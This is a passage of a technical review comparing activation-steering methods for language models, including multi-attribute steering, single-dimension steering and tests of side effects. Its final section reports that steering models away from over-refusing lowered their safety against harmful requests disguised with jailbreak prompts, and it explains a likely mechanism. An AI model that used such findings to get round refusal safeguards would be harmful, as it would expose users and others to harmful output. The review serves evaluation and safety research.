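K-Steering scored higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception is two tones in Mistral, although the paper's text claims a win in every case. K-Steering already leads with one attribute, where no second vector can interfere, so much of its advantage probably comes from steering each attribute better. (Its DebateMix scores are also identical in the two models for one, two and three styles, which is a surprising coincidence.)

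The falling numbers don't show that interference grows with the number of attributes, because the largest possible rise also shrinks. The classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so two tones can average at most 0.5 and three at most 0.33. Without steering, the average over all combinations of the six tones is 0.17, so the largest possible rise is 0.83 for one tone, 0.33 for two and 0.17 for three. On ToneBank in OLMo, K-Steering achieved 44%, 63% and 54% of those maximums.

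The researchers also used a judge model to compare the answers for the combinations where the two methods' classifier scores differed most. The judge chose K-Steering in 10 of 15 cases. But with three attributes, where interference should matter most, it chose the averaged vectors in three of five cases.

The advantage also disappeared when both methods steered every layer. In six tests that steered towards one debate style and away from another, each method did better in two and they tied in two. Per-token strengths also lost most of their advantage when Heyman and Vandeputte steered all layers, so both refinements may mainly make up for the limits of steering a single layer.

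Ghasemi and colleagues' own method, ORBIT, combines the attributes in a single rotation of the hidden state and needs no trained classifier. They report that it outperforms both plain addition and K-Steering. However, it also computes a gate for each attribute at each token:

$$g_k = \max(0,\, -h \cdot b_k)$$

where $b_k$ is the attribute's direction. A token that already points towards an attribute gets no correction for it. ORBIT's results therefore combine the effects of rotation and of choosing tokens, and can't show how much better geometry achieves alone.

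### Steering single dimensions

Another explanation for side effects is that methods steer too much of the hidden state at once. A typical method changes all 128 numbers that an attention head produces, or all of the several thousand in the hidden state. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that these blocks mix helpful, irrelevant and harmful dimensions. When the model multiplies a vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the result is a sum over the matrix's columns:

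$$Wx = \sum_i x_i\, W_{:,i}$$

Raising $x_i$ therefore adds more of column $i$, and different columns favour different output words.

To test this, the researchers steered 32 of the 128 dimensions of one attention head in Llama-2-7B-Chat, one at a time, on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. The best dimension raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, while steering the whole head gave 73.7%. Some other dimensions lowered accuracy. Steering four helpful dimensions together beat the best one alone, but including two harmful ones reduced the gain. The single dimension's lead over the whole head is only about 27 of 3,270 questions, and choosing the best of 32 in hindsight exaggerates it. There is stronger evidence that some dimensions help and others hurt, because the researchers found the same pattern in several heads and MLPs.

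Their method, AUSteer, chooses dimensions by comparing right and wrong answers to the same questions. For each dimension, $r_i^+$ is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher value, and $r_i^-$ the share in which it has the lower value. The method keeps at most 100 of the most consistent dimensions and multiplies each value:

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; \begin{cases} (1 + \alpha\, r_i^+)\,x_i & \text{if } r_i^+ > r_i^- \\ (1 - \alpha\, r_i^-)\,x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

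On five reasoning and maths tests in Llama-2-7B-Chat, AUSteer averaged 61.3%, compared with 59.5% for the best competing method and 56.0% without steering. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, accuracy fell from 82.8% with fewer than 100 steered dimensions to 77.2% with 200 and 70.8% with 1,000, which is no better than the unsteered model.

Why AUSteer works is less clear, because multiplication can move a value the wrong way. If a dimension averages −1 for right answers and −3 for wrong ones, steering toward right answers should raise the value, but multiplying −3 by a number above 1 lowers it.

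Multiplication also changes large values much more than values near zero, so AUSteer steers some tokens much more than others without a rule for choosing them. Replacing the multiplication with the addition of a constant lowered average accuracy in Gemma-2-9B by 1.9 points. Some of AUSteer's advantage may therefore come from varying the strength between tokens, as the gated methods do.

Feng and colleagues steer for one task at a time, so they don't measure interference between attributes. They find that different tasks share very few of the chosen dimensions, but chance would produce the same result. Two random sets of 100 from the roughly 131,000 dimensions they count in Llama-2-7B would share fewer than 0.1 on average. Vectors with no dimensions in common are perpendicular, but the columns of $W$ that these dimensions control can still overlap, since nothing makes those columns perpendicular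 to each other.

### Side effects that standard tests miss

Most of the comparisons above score the steered attributes and perhaps a test of general ability. A method can pass both and still damage a closely related behaviour. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call the absence of such side effects specificity and divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
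- Control specificity means that a related behaviour that should stay the same does so.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unusual or adversarial inputs.

Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight tested general specificity, two at least partly tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

In their main experiment, they try to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour is refusing harmful requests. The robust test uses the same harmful requests, each preceded by a jailbreak prompt written to get around the model's safeguards. The table shows scores before and after steering with difference-of-means vectors. The safety scores come from a model trained to detect harmful content.

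| Model | Answers harmless requests | Safe on harmful requests | Safe with jailbreak prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 | 0.55 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.29 |

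With jailbreak prompts, safety fell by 15 to 28 points in all four models. The test on ordinary harmful requests showed a significant loss in only one. None of the changes in MMLU was statistically significant, so someone who ran only the tests in the first and last columns would conclude that steering worked well.

These losses occurred even though the researchers tried to protect refusal. They included refusals of harmful requests among the vectors' positive examples, and they chose the strength and "intervention position" (which could mean the layer, the token or both) to balance the two behaviours. One of the four other methods they tested makes the steering vector perpendicular to a direction for refusing harmful requests. This method largely preserved safety on ordinary harmful requests but still lost 9 to 25 points with jailbreak prompts.

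Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to follow a supplied text that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models stayed fluent and still answered well when given no text, but became more likely to be misled by irrelevant text.

The researchers suggest that safety fell because a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also encourages it to answer harmful ones disguised by jailbreak prompts. In Qwen, these prompts moved the last token's hidden states for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a two-dimensional plot of one layer. If the explanation is right, gates that use hidden states to choose which tokens to steer could fail in the same way, because disguising a request would change those states too.
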